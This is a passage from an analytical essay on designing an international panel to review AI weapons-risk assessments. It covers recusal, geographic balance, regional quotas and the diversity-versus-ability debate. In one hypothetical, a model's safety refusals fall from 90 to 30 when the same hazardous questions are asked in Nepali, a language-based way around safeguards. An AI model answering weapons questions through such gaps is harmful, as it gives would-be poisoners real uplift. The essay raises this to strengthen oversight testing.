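The mildest remedy for a conflict of interest is recusal, or standing aside from a particular case. In September 2026 the chair of a British innovation agency took a role at Anthropic, which said he would recuse himself from any matters involving the company, according to MLex's *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*. This can work if the company is a small part of the agency's business. But a panel on AI weapons risks would deal with the same few developers repeatedly, so a member with ties to one of them would often have to stand aside.

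Suppose such a panel has 12 members, four of whom have tested leading models. Two of the four work for American AI companies, one for the American government's testing institute and one for a non-profit. If the panel reviews an American assessment that covers both companies' models, three of the four testers have to stand aside, leaving one experienced tester for what may be the panel's most important review.

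Recusal does not prevent indirect influence. A company's researcher may stay out of the review of her employer's model but help decide how demanding a test must be when the panel reviews a competitor's model. The panel will probably apply the same standard to her employer later.

Recusal works rather better for ties to governments than for ties to companies. An Indian member would stand aside when the panel reviewed India's assessment and could take part in most other reviews. It is harder to decide whether a member should stand aside when the country under review is a close ally or bitter rival of their own.

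A cap allows some members to have industry ties but limits their number. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), the Oxford proposal, would keep anyone with direct ties to industry or government off the main expert committee. Each working group of 15 to 20 experts could include up to three with industry ties, or 15 to 20 per cent. The four technology company employees on the UN AI Panel make up only 10 per cent of its members, but the UN does not limit the total number from industry. It allows up to two members per employer, so 20 companies could fill all 40 seats.

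How much a cap on company employees achieves depends on how the panel makes decisions. If a group of 15 votes by simple majority, three company employees need five allies to win. If it works by consensus, one of them can hold up a sentence. At a United Nations briefing in July 2026, Maria Ressa called the UN's preliminary report "the minimum we all agree on" and said the most contested findings had needed the most negotiation. According to the report, it reflects only a "broad consensus" and not every member is expected to endorse every point, so a lone objector may have had less power than Ressa's remark suggests. Even under majority voting, the other members may defer to the three company employees if only they have run the tests in question.

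Company staff could instead appear as witnesses without a vote. They would answer the panel's questions, preferably in writing, and leave before it discussed its verdict. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input*, the full version of the Oxford proposal, recommends a similar but standing arrangement, in which an industry advisory council, including large developers, smaller firms and companies that use AI, would keep the experts informed about new risks and trends. The OPCW's AI group used its guest speakers in a similar way. Witnesses can often help without seeing a government's test questions, which removes much of the security problem. Any partisanship also matters less, because everyone knows whom they work for.

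Witnesses may answer only what the panel asks. In the poisoner case, the ministry explained the 90 refusals only after the reviewer had asked about the wrong answers. A witness from the company might have known that the refusals hid the model's real ability and not said so. Some voting members therefore need to have run such tests themselves, and they would have to come from government institutes, universities and non-profits.

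If a panel that passes judgement can find enough experts without current ties to AI developers, it seems better to hear the developers' current employees and shareholders as witnesses than to admit a limited number of them as members. The panel could question them when it needed to, but they would not vote. Some government ties would be unavoidable, and the panel would handle those through recusal. Someone who had left a company and sold their shares could become a full member, perhaps after waiting a year.

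## What geographic balance counts and what it achieves

"Geographic balance" can refer to members' citizenship, place of work, place of training, regional group or country's level of development, and a panel can look balanced on one of these but lopsided on another. For example, Aleksandra Korolova, a member of the UN AI Panel, is a Latvian citizen with a doctorate from Stanford and a post at Princeton. She counts towards Eastern Europe in the UN's regional groups and comes from a rich country.

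### The UN panel's 40 seats

The United Nations describes its panel as including people from all five regions, which is true by citizenship. The members have 37 nationalities, and China, Germany and the United States have two members each. The table's percentages are rounded and its population shares are approximate. The Western group includes Israel, Türkiye and the United States. Members appear under a different region in the last column only if their UN profile shows a main job there.

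| Regional group | Members by citizenship | Share of seats | Share of UN member states | Share of world population | Members by place of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 20% | 28% | 19% | 4 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 25% | 28% | 58% | 9 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 8% | 12% | 4% | 2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 17% | 8% | 3 |
| Western Europe and Others | 15 | 38% | 15% | 12% | 22 |
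| Total | 40 | | | | 40 |

The Western group has more than twice its share of seats, whether measured by number of states or by population. All four other groups have too few if seats should follow the number of states, but only Asia-Pacific does if they should follow population, in which case it would have 23 seats instead of ten. The region has more than 50 states, so it could fill 23 seats under the limit of two members per nationality, but that limit keeps the largest countries far below their share of population. China and India have more than a third of the world's people and can hold at most four seats between them.

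If members are counted by where they work rather than by citizenship, the Western group has a majority and Africa loses half its members. Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso works in Luxembourg, Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal at Princeton, Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt in Zurich and Rita Orji of Nigeria in Canada. Hoda Heidari of Iran and Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis also work at American universities. At least six citizens of developing countries therefore work in Europe or North America. People who move abroad often keep ties at home. Bissyandé, for example, co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso.

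At least 21 of the 40 members are citizens of countries in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean or Asia outside Japan, but three of those countries, South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, are rich. Four members come from countries on the UN's list of the least developed. Only one of the 40, Joyce Nakatumba Nabende of Makerere University in Uganda, clearly works in such a country.

Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion* claims that more than two thirds of the members come from the Global North or have a second nationality there. The UN lists only one nationality per member, and by that list at most 19 of the 40 are from the North. The claim therefore depends on second nationalities, which the UN does not publish. Dual citizenship complicates any rule based on nationality. Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion*, warned that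 the limit of two members per nationality could exclude some dual citizens.

Envoy also claims that most members studied at elite universities in North America and Europe. This is plausible but hard to check, because most of the UN's profiles leave out where members studied. Five profiles of members from outside the Western group include it. Four of these list American or British universities, and Jian Wang's lists Hangzhou University.

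### The IPCC's authors

The same differences appear in a much larger group, the 664 authors working on the IPCC's current assessment. The IPCC counts 51 per cent of them as coming from developing countries and economies in transition (mostly former communist countries), up from 44 per cent in the previous assessment. Tandon (2025), in *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, an analysis for the climate news site Carbon Brief, found that half the authors were citizens of the Global South but only 42 per cent worked there. The 51 and 50 per cent figures cover different sets of countries, because Tandon's Global South excludes all of Europe, including its economies in transition, and includes rich Asian countries such as Singapore.

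Some authors work outside their country of citizenship. Of the 59 authors who work in Britain, 28 are citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile. Thirteen authors work at Saudi institutions, but only five are Saudi. Britain has the most authors by place of work, followed by the United States with 55. The count that put the United States first, with 46 Americans, presumably went by citizenship.

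The share of authors from the South has long been rising, from a very low start. *Who participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and why* (Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar, 2011) found that Europe and North America accounted for 73 per cent of participation in the first four assessments, published from 1990 to 2007, and that 45 per cent of countries never had an author. Now 42 per cent of authors work in the South, a record for a main assessment, though some shorter reports have had a higher share. But richer developing countries such as China and Brazil account for much of the rise. Countries that the World Bank classes as low or lower-middle income supplied only 14 per cent of authors in the sixth assessment, which ended in 2023.

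Where members trained has probably changed least. Esteve Corbera, a researcher in Barcelona, and his colleagues studied the CVs of the people who wrote the IPCC's 2014 report on limiting climate change. More of them had trained in the United States and Britain than anywhere else, although the formal list of countries was much more varied.

Selectors cannot determine from a CV what counts as being "from" a region. Slade, Pathak and colleagues, all former members of the IPCC's support staff, ask in *Back to basics for the IPCC* (2024) whether someone born in the North who lives and works in the South represents the North or the South, and which of the two is represented by someone born in the South who left many years ago. The answer should depend on what the panel wants geographic balance to achieve.

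### The case from legitimacy

The usual argument for geographic balance is that people affected by a decision should have a say in it, that members from different places bring knowledge of local conditions, and that governments trust reports their own nationals helped to write. If all three premises hold, a balanced panel is fairer, better informed and more widely believed.

The premise about having a say partly fits weapons risks, because a model released in California or Hangzhou can help a poisoner in Nairobi, and Kenyans have no vote on the release. But a review panel would not decide on releases. It would judge whether a government's evidence supported its conclusions, and its members would serve in a personal capacity. Ottley does not speak for Saint Kitts and Nevis on the UN panel, so it is unclear how her seat gives the country's people a say. They would have more influence through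 a body of governments that decided what to do about the panel's findings.

Some of a reviewer's decisions involve values as well as evidence, such as how small a risk is worth reporting or whose safety a test should consider. People from different countries may well decide these differently, and they may also want the panel to work on something else. In *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, a paper from the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, Danish (2026) asked the UN panel to prioritise AI's economic effects, access to AI and the fragmented state of AI governance, but did not list weapons. Three months later, Tucker and colleagues found that the panel's preliminary report emphasised the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk. Although 25 of the panel's 40 members came from outside the Western group, the report did not obviously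 follow the agenda Danish wanted, but one report is too little to show whose priorities prevailed.

### Whether members from the South are heard

A member's local knowledge can improve a report only if it gets into the text. This is difficult at the IPCC because its authors mostly assess published research. About 10 per cent of the current authors work in Africa, but African Arguments' *We're not quite there yet* (2024) puts Africa's share of authors in the climate literature at 1 per cent. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, told the magazine that the organisation could not steer the world's science but could encourage the use of a wider range of literature.

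The people who lead IPCC chapters are less diverse than their teams. Standring and Lidskog (2021), in *(How) Does Diversity Still Matter for the IPCC?*, found that the growing diversity of authors had only partly reached the senior posts. One interviewee described men from the Global South who did not speak English as a first language falling silent in meetings. When the interviewee asked some of the "very loud voices" about it, they said they were panicking about the deadline and felt they had to push things through. A review panel with a few weeks to judge an assessment would face the same pressure.

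Several authors have complained publicly. The Intercept (2022) reported that Yamina Saheb, an energy economist with Algerian and French citizenship, was stunned by the treatment of researchers from the South. In *Diversity in IPCC author’s composition does not equate to inclusion*, Caretta and Maharaj (2024) drew on their own experience of the sixth assessment. Shobha Maharaj later led a group of 21 current and former authors who wrote *Adverse Climate*, a collection of personal accounts of barriers to taking part. In her *FAQs* about that paper, she warns against complacency over the 51 per cent figure and calls for an ombudsperson and a more open selection of authors. People with bad experiences are more likely to write such papers, so the accounts show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

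When members join also matters. IIED (2026), a development research institute, interviewed nine authors from the IPCC and IPBES, its counterpart for biodiversity, about the use of Indigenous knowledge. It recommends involving Indigenous people from the scoping stage, before a report's questions are settled. A review panel would do the equivalent by having members from all regions help write the standards for a good assessment. A Ugandan scientist who joins after the panel has decided which threats count can only comment on that decision.

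None of this work compares the conclusions of a varied team with those of a less varied one on the same question. Local knowledge plausibly improves reports, but the evidence is mostly people's sense that it is missing.

### Whether an author's country changes the text

The best statistical evidence that an author's country matters comes from Crippa and Bayer's *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (2026), a study of the IPCC's 2022 summary for policymakers on limiting climate change. Governments submitted 4,954 comments on the draft. Crippa and Bayer matched about 3,600 of them to the scientists responsible for the relevant passage and counted how many of those scientists worked in the commenting country.

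When a government commented on the text, the estimated probability that the authors changed it in response was 0.43 if no academic on the team worked in that government's country, and 0.63 if about a third of the team did. The comparison accounts for some passages attracting more changes and some governments' comments being more successful overall. Crippa and Bayer attribute the difference to career incentives, since an academic may gain research money or a government appointment if a report takes up the home government's priorities. They do not think governments pressure the authors, partly because they found no clear effect for authors who worked for ministries, companies or other non-research employers.

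The method does not rule out a more innocent explanation, that a country strong in, say, wind power tends to have both more authors on the energy chapter and better comments about it. Crippa and Bayer also ran an experiment in which 167 IPCC authors each judged six invented comments, half of them labelled as coming from the government of the country where the author worked. The academics did not favour their own governments' comments, and the small group from outside research judged their governments' comments more harshly. The experiment was too small to detect a modest effect. Crippa and Bayer suggest that authors behave differently when they decide alone and someone can see their choice.

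If the suggestion is right, a review panel could reduce favouritism by recording which member dealt with each government comment. It should in any case keep members from handling comments from the government of the country where they work. Crippa and Bayer define a national tie by country of employment because that is where careers are made. About a quarter of the authors they studied were not citizens of the country they worked in, so a recusal rule based only on citizenship would miss their ties to that country.

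Governments can also influence a report without having an author on it. Saint Lucia had few or no authors on the relevant teams, but the IPCC accepted an unusually high share of its comments. A review panel could give every government the right to comment on its standards and methods and to receive a written answer. This would take fewer resources than a seat and would not make the panel bigger.

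### Whether seats win trust

When Bert Bolin was asked to become the IPCC's first chair, he replied that many countries, especially developing ones, "simply do not trust assessments" in which their scientists and policymakers took no part, according to Slade and colleagues. *Brazilian Climate Epistemers' Multiple Epistemes*, a study of Brazilian climate scientists, found the same belief among the IPCC's leaders. One of Standring and Lidskog's interviewees thought the right six white European men could write a very good climate report, but it would have a fraction of the impact.

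These are insiders' views. Bolin spoke before the IPCC had produced anything, and people who later worked on its reports would naturally like to think that recruiting authors around the world had been worth the effort. They may be right, but governments have not always acted as they expected.

Brazil is the clearest exception. Lahsen (2009), in *A Science-Policy Interface in the Global South*, examined a dispute over whether the Amazon absorbs much more carbon than it releases. Some Brazilian scientists thought it did, but important Brazilian decision-makers rejected their interpretation, arguing that training and contacts abroad had biased the scientists towards foreign interests. The scientists were Brazilian, and many worked in Brazil, but the officials cared about where they had trained. By that standard, much of the UN AI Panel would not represent the countries its members are listed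 under.

The United States had two nationals on the UN panel and still voted against appointing it. By Danish's figures, the vote was 117 to 2 with 2 abstentions, so 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. Envoy reports that small island states and smaller African countries were absent more often than others, and interprets this as quiet dissatisfaction. They could equally have been absent because small missions miss a lot of votes.

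Having a national on the panel is probably more a condition for a government to take a report seriously than a reason to accept it. It removes one easy objection, but a government may have others. Rahimi-Midani reports that Iran declared during the negotiations that the selection of experts must remain "firmly under the authority of Member States". An Iranian citizen at an American university, chosen by the Secretary-General, hardly meets that demand.

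### Seats without laboratories behind them

Some critics think the discussion of seats overlooks a more basic problem, which is countries' lack of scientific capacity at home. Envoy's writer, who worked at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, recalls meetings full of senior officials from developing countries. Many of those countries had few nuclear scientists and weak research institutions, so the officials had little expertise at home to draw on. Scientists who had trained abroad often had no laboratory to return to. The writer expects the same problem with AI.

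This is a serious objection for a review panel. When a British member doubts a test result, colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute can rerun the test. A member from a country with no such institute has the same vote, but would have to take the result on trust or ask the British member for help.

The objection can also become an excuse, because selectors who assume that a region has no experts will not look for any. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, considered whether a shortage of African climate experts could explain why the IPCC had so few African authors, and found this explanation unconvincing. Its own database listed more than 170 African research organisations working on climate. Far fewer organisations anywhere test AI models for weapons risks, so the shortage in this field is surely more real, and it makes regional quotas hard to fill with qualified people.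 But a panel also needs chemists, biologists and people who know how their countries control dangerous materials, and every region has some.

### Local knowledge about weapons risks

Local knowledge matters to the IPCC because climate change affects places differently. A nerve agent probably works the same way everywhere, but how easily someone could make one varies from place to place, as does how much an AI model would help. A government assessing its own model might assume, without saying so, that the user lives in a country like its own.

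An assessment may conclude, for example, that a model adds little danger because a poisoner could not buy the ingredients. That may be true where sellers check identities and laboratories count their stocks, but false in a country where a farm shop sells a similar chemical for cash. Someone who has inspected laboratories there would notice the assumption at once.

Geographic balance can also widen the range of languages tested. Suppose the ministry in the poisoner case asked its 200 questions only in English, and the model refused 90. A Nepali chemist on the panel asks for a test in Nepali, and the model refuses only 30. If it answers as accurately as it did in English, it gets about 93 questions right, or 46 per cent, slightly better than the chemists with doctorates, and nobody has tampered with its safeguards. It might make more mistakes in Nepali, so the ministry would have to run the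 test to find out. The result would matter well beyond Nepal, since anyone can use translation software.

Members may also know which open-weight models universities and small companies in their region have adopted, and whether versions without safeguards are circulating. Developers have no full record of who uses these models, because anyone can download and run them. Leslie Teo, the UN panel's Singaporean member, leads the development of SEA-LION, an open-source language model for Southeast Asia, and would be well placed to provide this information.

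People gain most local knowledge by working in a place. A Kenyan professor who has spent 15 years in Canada may know less about laboratories in Nairobi than a foreigner who inspects them. A panel that wants this knowledge should therefore count where members work or have recently worked, and treat citizenship separately, as a matter of political acceptance. It could also get some of this knowledge from witnesses, if someone on the panel thinks to ask.

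### Time, travel, chairs and training

Paying for members' time is probably the most useful way to support those from poorer countries. IPCC authors are volunteers, and Slade and colleagues report that employers' unwillingness to relieve them of other duties was a particular problem in the Global South. The UN AI Panel does not pay its members either. A review panel could pay universities to release members from some of their duties. Paying for 30 per cent of the time of ten academics, each earning $50,000 a year, would cost $150,000 a year, a modest sum for an international body. The money should come from the panel's own budget, because a member whose time is paid for by a government or company has a new conflict of interest.

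A lack of money can also slow everyone's work. When the EU and Japan wanted a faster timetable for the current IPCC assessment, China, India, Saudi Arabia and Kenya resisted. According to CarbonCopy, they argued that haste would harm the science and limit participation by developing countries already short of funds. Funding the participants would at least show how much of the resistance was about money.

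The IPCC pays for travel from a trust fund, but it sometimes booked journeys so long and tiring that authors could not attend. Slade and colleagues point out that a year's broadband and software could cost less than one flight. Paying for broadband and software makes sense for a climate panel, but reviewers of weapons-risk assessments would also need flights because they would have to read some material in a secure room.

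Access to evidence deserves the same attention as access to meetings. During the sixth assessment, authors without a good university library had to send search requests to UN librarians, who often could not get the papers either, so they relied on colleagues in the North to send them articles. Members of a review panel would similarly need access to AI models and the computing power to test them. A shared testing facility, open to every member on the same terms, would partly answer Envoy's objection about seats without capacity.

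Each IPCC working group has two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. This guarantees developing countries a senior post, but the developed country's government normally hosts and pays for the support staff. In the sixth assessment, some staff worked alongside the developing-country co-chair, which seems a better arrangement. The UN AI Panel's co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, are a similar pair. A review panel could copy the pairing at little expense, but it should put the staff under both chairs, because those who draft the papers and arrange the meetings have considerable influence over the result.

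Training posts take the longest to show results. ICTP's *Global Climate Excellence* describes a programme that chose 57 early-career scientists from more than 5,000 applicants to assist the IPCC's chapter teams. The 57 come from 28 countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. Wellcome, a British research charity, pays for stipends, equipment and travel over four years, partly so that chapter leaders from developing countries have proper help. The organisers expect some of the scientists to become lead authors in later assessments, though it is too early to know whether they will. The InterAcademy Partnership, which helps run the programme, has also held seminars to help academies find and nominate qualified authors.

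About 90 people applied for each post, so there was no shortage of willing candidates. A review panel could run a similar scheme, but it could not share a government's test questions with 57 assistants. Trainees could start by reviewing invented assessments and move on to real ones once the panel and the governments concerned trusted them. The experts in Trieste did something similar when they rehearsed a meeting of a body that did not yet exist.

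## Scarce expertise and the cost of regional quotas

A seat reserved for one region cannot go to a stronger candidate from another. How much expertise a panel loses this way depends on how many qualified people each region has, and few regions have many people who could judge an assessment of AI weapons risks.

### Five skills and one trial

A panel needs members who know the chemistry, biology and nuclear science of weapons, the statistics of trials on people, and the secrecy rules on what the panel may read, store and publish. It also needs members who have tested AI models and members who have attacked or defended computer networks. Counting chemistry, biology and nuclear science separately, that makes seven specialisms. Two people for each, so that one recusal does not leave a gap, would fill 14 seats. A panel of ten would therefore depend on members who cover more than one specialism.

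Reviewers would have to judge evidence such as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a public trial from February 2026 by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, working alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

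A statistician on the panel would object if a government quoted these figures as proof that AI gives novices no help. So few people finished that the trial would probably have missed the effect even if AI had doubled the completion rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit both a large reduction and a large increase.

The researchers also pooled all five tasks in an unplanned analysis, which suggested that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Among those who attended nearly every session, 79.7 per cent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 62.5 per cent of the others. That difference is statistically significant, but the comparison leaves out 25 people and is one of several. A government that wanted to raise the alarm could quote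 it just as selectively.

A biologist would ask how well the virus in the trial, a type widely used in gene therapy, stands in for a dangerous one. Someone who had tested AI models would notice that the researchers used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so refusals probably did not hide much of the models' ability. The same person would want to know how well the participants used the models. They had four hours of training, and the models often gave them wrong genetic sequences for one of the tasks. A newer model might not make those mistakes, and the models in the trial date from mid-2025. (Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.)

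A network specialist would have less to do here, but could check how well the researchers had kept the internet-only group from using chatbots, which four of its members admitted doing occasionally. If a government ran a similar trial in secret, the panel would also need someone who knew which details a published finding could include.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) raises a different statistical problem. In the study, ten people without a science background spent two months on written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 people with science and programming experience typically did one longer computer task each. The first group answered a great many questions but still had only ten people, and a reviewer without statistical training could easily mistake the number of answers for the sample size.

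### Where the experts work

There seems to be no public count of people with these skills, so the evidence on where they work is indirect. Private companies produced 91 per cent of the notable AI models released in 2025, according to the United Nations' preliminary report. American institutions produced 59 such models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The report finds that expertise in evaluating models is concentrated where companies build them, and that most countries, including many rich ones, cannot assess the most capable models themselves. Government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share.

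These figures are counts of models, and a country can have good testers without building any. Individual careers also suggest where the expertise is. Of the 12 people who wrote up the laboratory trial, ten worked for Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, one worked for METR and one was independent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists contributors from Apollo Research, which tests AI models, and from a think tank, several universities and a British government research agency. Samantha Arnett, who sits on a committee of the US National Academies, which advise on science, investigates chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse at OpenAI. She previously held senior national security posts in the US government. Hers is only one case, but companies can probably outbid governments for such people.

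Defence laboratories have most of the experience with weapons. The OPCW has recruited from these laboratories but not from the British or American institutes that test AI models, so people who know both weapons science and model testing may be much rarer than people who know only one.

Security clearances reduce the pool further, because an expert who holds one usually needs permission to take part. The country under review will also want to vet its reviewers. Suppose 100 people in the world have both tested models and worked in one of the weapons sciences. AI developers employ 45 of them, governments and defence laboratories 30, and universities and non-profits 25. If the panel hears the developers' staff only as witnesses, 55 remain. If governments release a third of their 30 people, 35 remain. If the country under review accepts four in five of those, the panel has 28 people to choose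 from, some of whom may be unavailable. These numbers are invented, but the real pool would shrink in much the same way.

### Weapons and cyber expertise on the UN panel

Only one of the 40 biographies the United Nations has published for its AI panel mentions cybersecurity, that of Lior Rokach, an Israeli professor who applies machine learning to cybersecurity, healthcare and bioinformatics. None mentions chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or biosecurity. The closest are probably those of Bilal Mateen, who trained as a physician, and Melahat Bilge Demirköz, a physicist who studies radiation in space.

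The biographies are only a few lines long, so they leave a lot out. Yoshua Bengio's, for example, does not mention that he chaired the International AI Safety Report, which covers weapons risks at length. The gap is also unsurprising because the mandate is non-military, and the UN General Assembly asked for expertise "in artificial intelligence and related fields".

The panel has nevertheless had to deal with security. Its July report has more than a page on the cyber abilities of the latest models but mentions biological threats only in passing. According to the United Nations, the panel's first thematic brief was on the Hugging Face break-in. The panel may have had help, because the resolution allows it to set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. Informal advice can make up for a missing skill in a survey, but in a review, an outsider whom nobody had vetted or appointed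 would be supplying part of the verdict.

### What a reserved seat costs

If every candidate has a score for expertise, the selectors' problem is to choose *n* people with the highest possible total score, including at least *m* from each region. They can solve it by taking the *m* highest-scoring candidates from every region and filling the remaining seats with the highest scorers left, wherever they come from.

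In an invented example, five regions nominate 20 candidates for ten seats. Region W has many experts, P has a few, and A, L and E have two each.

| Region | Candidates' scores |
|---|---|
| W | 95, 94, 93, 92, 91, 90, 89, 88, 87, 86 |
| P | 94, 92, 90, 84 |
| A | 88, 80 |
| L | 86, 78 |
| E | 85, 75 |

The next table shows the best panel under three rules.

| Rule | Seats for W | P | A | L | E | Total score | Mean |
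|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quota | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 920 | 92.0 |
| At least one seat per region | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 910 | 91.0 |
| At least two seats per region | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 867 | 86.7 |

Reserving one seat per region lowers the panel's total score by ten points. The best candidates from A, L and E, who scored 88, 86 and 85, replace people who scored 90, 90 and 89. Reserving a second seat per region lowers the total by another 43 points, because people who scored 80, 78 and 75 replace people who scored 93, 92 and 91.

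Most of the additional loss in expertise comes from the people who join the panel. The three who leave score seven points higher in total than the three who left before, but the three who join score 26 points lower than the three who joined before. A region with few experts may have one who is nearly as good as anyone in the world, while its next best is much weaker. The expertise lost to a quota therefore depends more on how quickly a region's scores fall after its best candidate than on its average score.

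Regional quotas would lower the mean less on a larger panel. With 15 seats and two reserved for each region, the mean would be 88.2, which is 2.1 points below that of the best possible panel of 15. With ten seats, the gap is 5.3 points. The five extra seats would all go to strong candidates from W and P, but five more people would see the test questions.

Adding up scores also ignores the fact that experts in different fields can't replace one another. A panel of ten chemists could have the highest total and be unable to assess a cyberattack. Suppose the panel must include someone who has run a laboratory trial on novices, and the only such candidate is the one from W who scored 87. Without a quota, including this person lowers the total by two points, because the person replaced scored 89. With one seat per region, the total falls by four. With two per region it falls by seven, because W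 has only two seats and one of them now goes to the 87 instead of the 94. If the panel needed three rare skills, each held by a different person from W, the two-per-region rule would make it impossible to appoint all three.

The rare skill could equally belong to someone in a small region. If the candidate from A who scored 80 were the only one who knew how loosely sellers in many countries control a certain chemical, selectors without a quota would have to drop the candidate who scored 89 to make room for this person. The panel with two seats per region would already include the candidate from A.

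### When the scores are wrong

The example so far assumes that the scores are accurate. The selectors might instead underrate every candidate from A, L and E by five points, perhaps because they rely on citations or on people they know. The mean of the panel without a quota would not change, because none of its members comes from those regions. With one reserved seat per region, the panel's true mean would be 92.5, which is higher than without a quota. With two per region, it would be 89.7, which is still lower than without a quota.

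The first reserved seat improves the panel if the selectors underrate these candidates by more than about 3.3 points each. The second improves it only if they underrate them by more than 14.3 points each. Bias in scoring is therefore a good argument for a small quota, but it justifies a large one only if the bias is very large. Otherwise, a large quota requires some other justification, such as legitimacy.

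Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, reached a similar result with a more general model. They studied the Rooney Rule, which requires American football teams to interview at least one minority candidate for head coach. In the model, a committee picks a few finalists from two groups. It judges the majority correctly but underestimates everyone in the other group by the same factor. If all its finalists come from the majority, the rule makes it replace the weakest of them with the best candidate from the other group.

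Whether this raises the finalists' expected quality depends on the bias, the relative size of the groups, the number of finalists and how rare outstanding candidates are. To see the effect of group size, suppose there are two finalists, and the chance that a candidate's value exceeds *t* is 1/*t*². If the groups are equally large, Kleinberg and Raghavan's formula implies that the rule helps once the committee underestimates the other group's values by a factor of about 1.85. If the other group has three candidates for every ten in the majority, the factor must be about nine, and few selectors can be that biased. A rule that helps with a given number of finalists also helps with one more.

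The model assumes that both groups have the same spread of talent. That assumption is reasonable for many jobs but doubtful for testing AI models for weapons risks, since a chemist in a country without a testing institute has had nowhere to learn how to do it. Selectors might give that chemist a low score that accurately reflects their experience but understates their talent.

A reserved seat may also improve later selections. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term* (2020) extends the model to several reserved places and repeated rounds of selection, assuming that selectors become less biased as they see what people from the underrated group can do. A review panel would get this benefit only if the selectors learned how well its members had performed, which is hard to judge when the work is secret.

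### Whether diverse groups beat the best individuals

Some supporters of diversity would deny that a quota weakens a panel at all. Their best-known source is *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), in which Hong and Page claimed that under certain conditions "diversity trumps ability". If this applied to review panels, picking the ten highest-scoring candidates would be a mistake even without any bias.

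Hong and Page's evidence is a computer simulation and a theorem. In the simulation, 2,000 points lie on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver has three step sizes, such as 1, 4 and 11, and moves forward by one of these steps whenever that leads to a higher value. When none of the steps does, the next member of the group takes over. The group stops when no member can reach a higher value.

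The ten best individual solvers averaged 92.56 as a group, but ten solvers picked at random averaged 94.53. The best solvers tended to use the same steps, so they got stuck in the same places. The random group's advantage was smaller when groups had 20 members.

The theorem is more general. It assumes that no solver always finds the best answer, that some solver can improve on any answer that isn't the best, and that one solver is better than all the rest. Under these assumptions, a random group outperforms a group of the best solvers at some group sizes.

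In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Thompson argued that the theorem was wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. The theorem needs a further assumption that no two answers have the same value. It also lets selectors draw unlimited copies of each solver. If they draw enough, the "best" group consists entirely of copies of the single best solver, who by assumption sometimes fails. The random group contains at least one copy of every solver, and all the solvers together always succeed, also by assumption. Employers can't hire multiple copies of the same person, so Thompson concluded that the theorem does not apply to choosing employees.

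Thompson reproduced the result of Hong and Page's simulation but attributed it to randomness. Groups whose members were chosen to differ as much as possible, by Hong and Page's measure, did worse than the median random group.

The replies supported part of the claim. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) report in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* that later work easily supplied the missing assumption and found diverse groups that regularly beat random ones. In their replication, nine random solvers did better than the nine best on 97.6 per cent of 1,000 circles. The result is solid, at least for the simulated problem.

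But Grim and colleagues found that the "best" solvers are merely lucky, not experts in any normal sense. The values are random, so doing well on one circle doesn't predict doing well on the next. When the researchers gave neighbouring points similar values, skill began to carry over between problems, and groups of experts usually won. The result also depended on how the group worked together and how many methods its members could draw on.

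In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) found another reason for the random groups' success. In nearly half the cases, the random group's members had all 12 possible step sizes between them, so the group could try every one. When the researchers gave the problem a structure that skilled solvers could exploit, groups of the best individuals did better when groups were small and tasks simpler, while random groups had a slight advantage when groups were larger and tasks more complex. Reijula and Kuorikoski accept the theorem's proof but see no responsible way to use it to choose a real team.

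Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, is harsher, and offers a rival theorem in which ability beats diversity under assumptions that exclude clones. The paper also gives a small example that is more useful for choosing a panel. There are four possible answers, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent. The best of three solvers can improve the 25 to a 50 and the 75 to a 100, but gets stuck at 50. The other two solvers have the same, lower, average. One of them can get from 50 to 75, so together with the best solver it always reaches 100. The other can only get from 25 to 50, which the best solver could already do, so that pair still gets stuck at 50.

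The two weaker solvers have equal scores and both differ from the best solver, but only one of them helps. Romaniega concludes that the theorem requires someone who can do what the others cannot. Selectors for a review panel should therefore first find out what their strongest candidates cannot do, then look for people who can. A Nepali chemist who thinks of testing the model in Nepali is worth a seat for that reason, even with a lower overall score.

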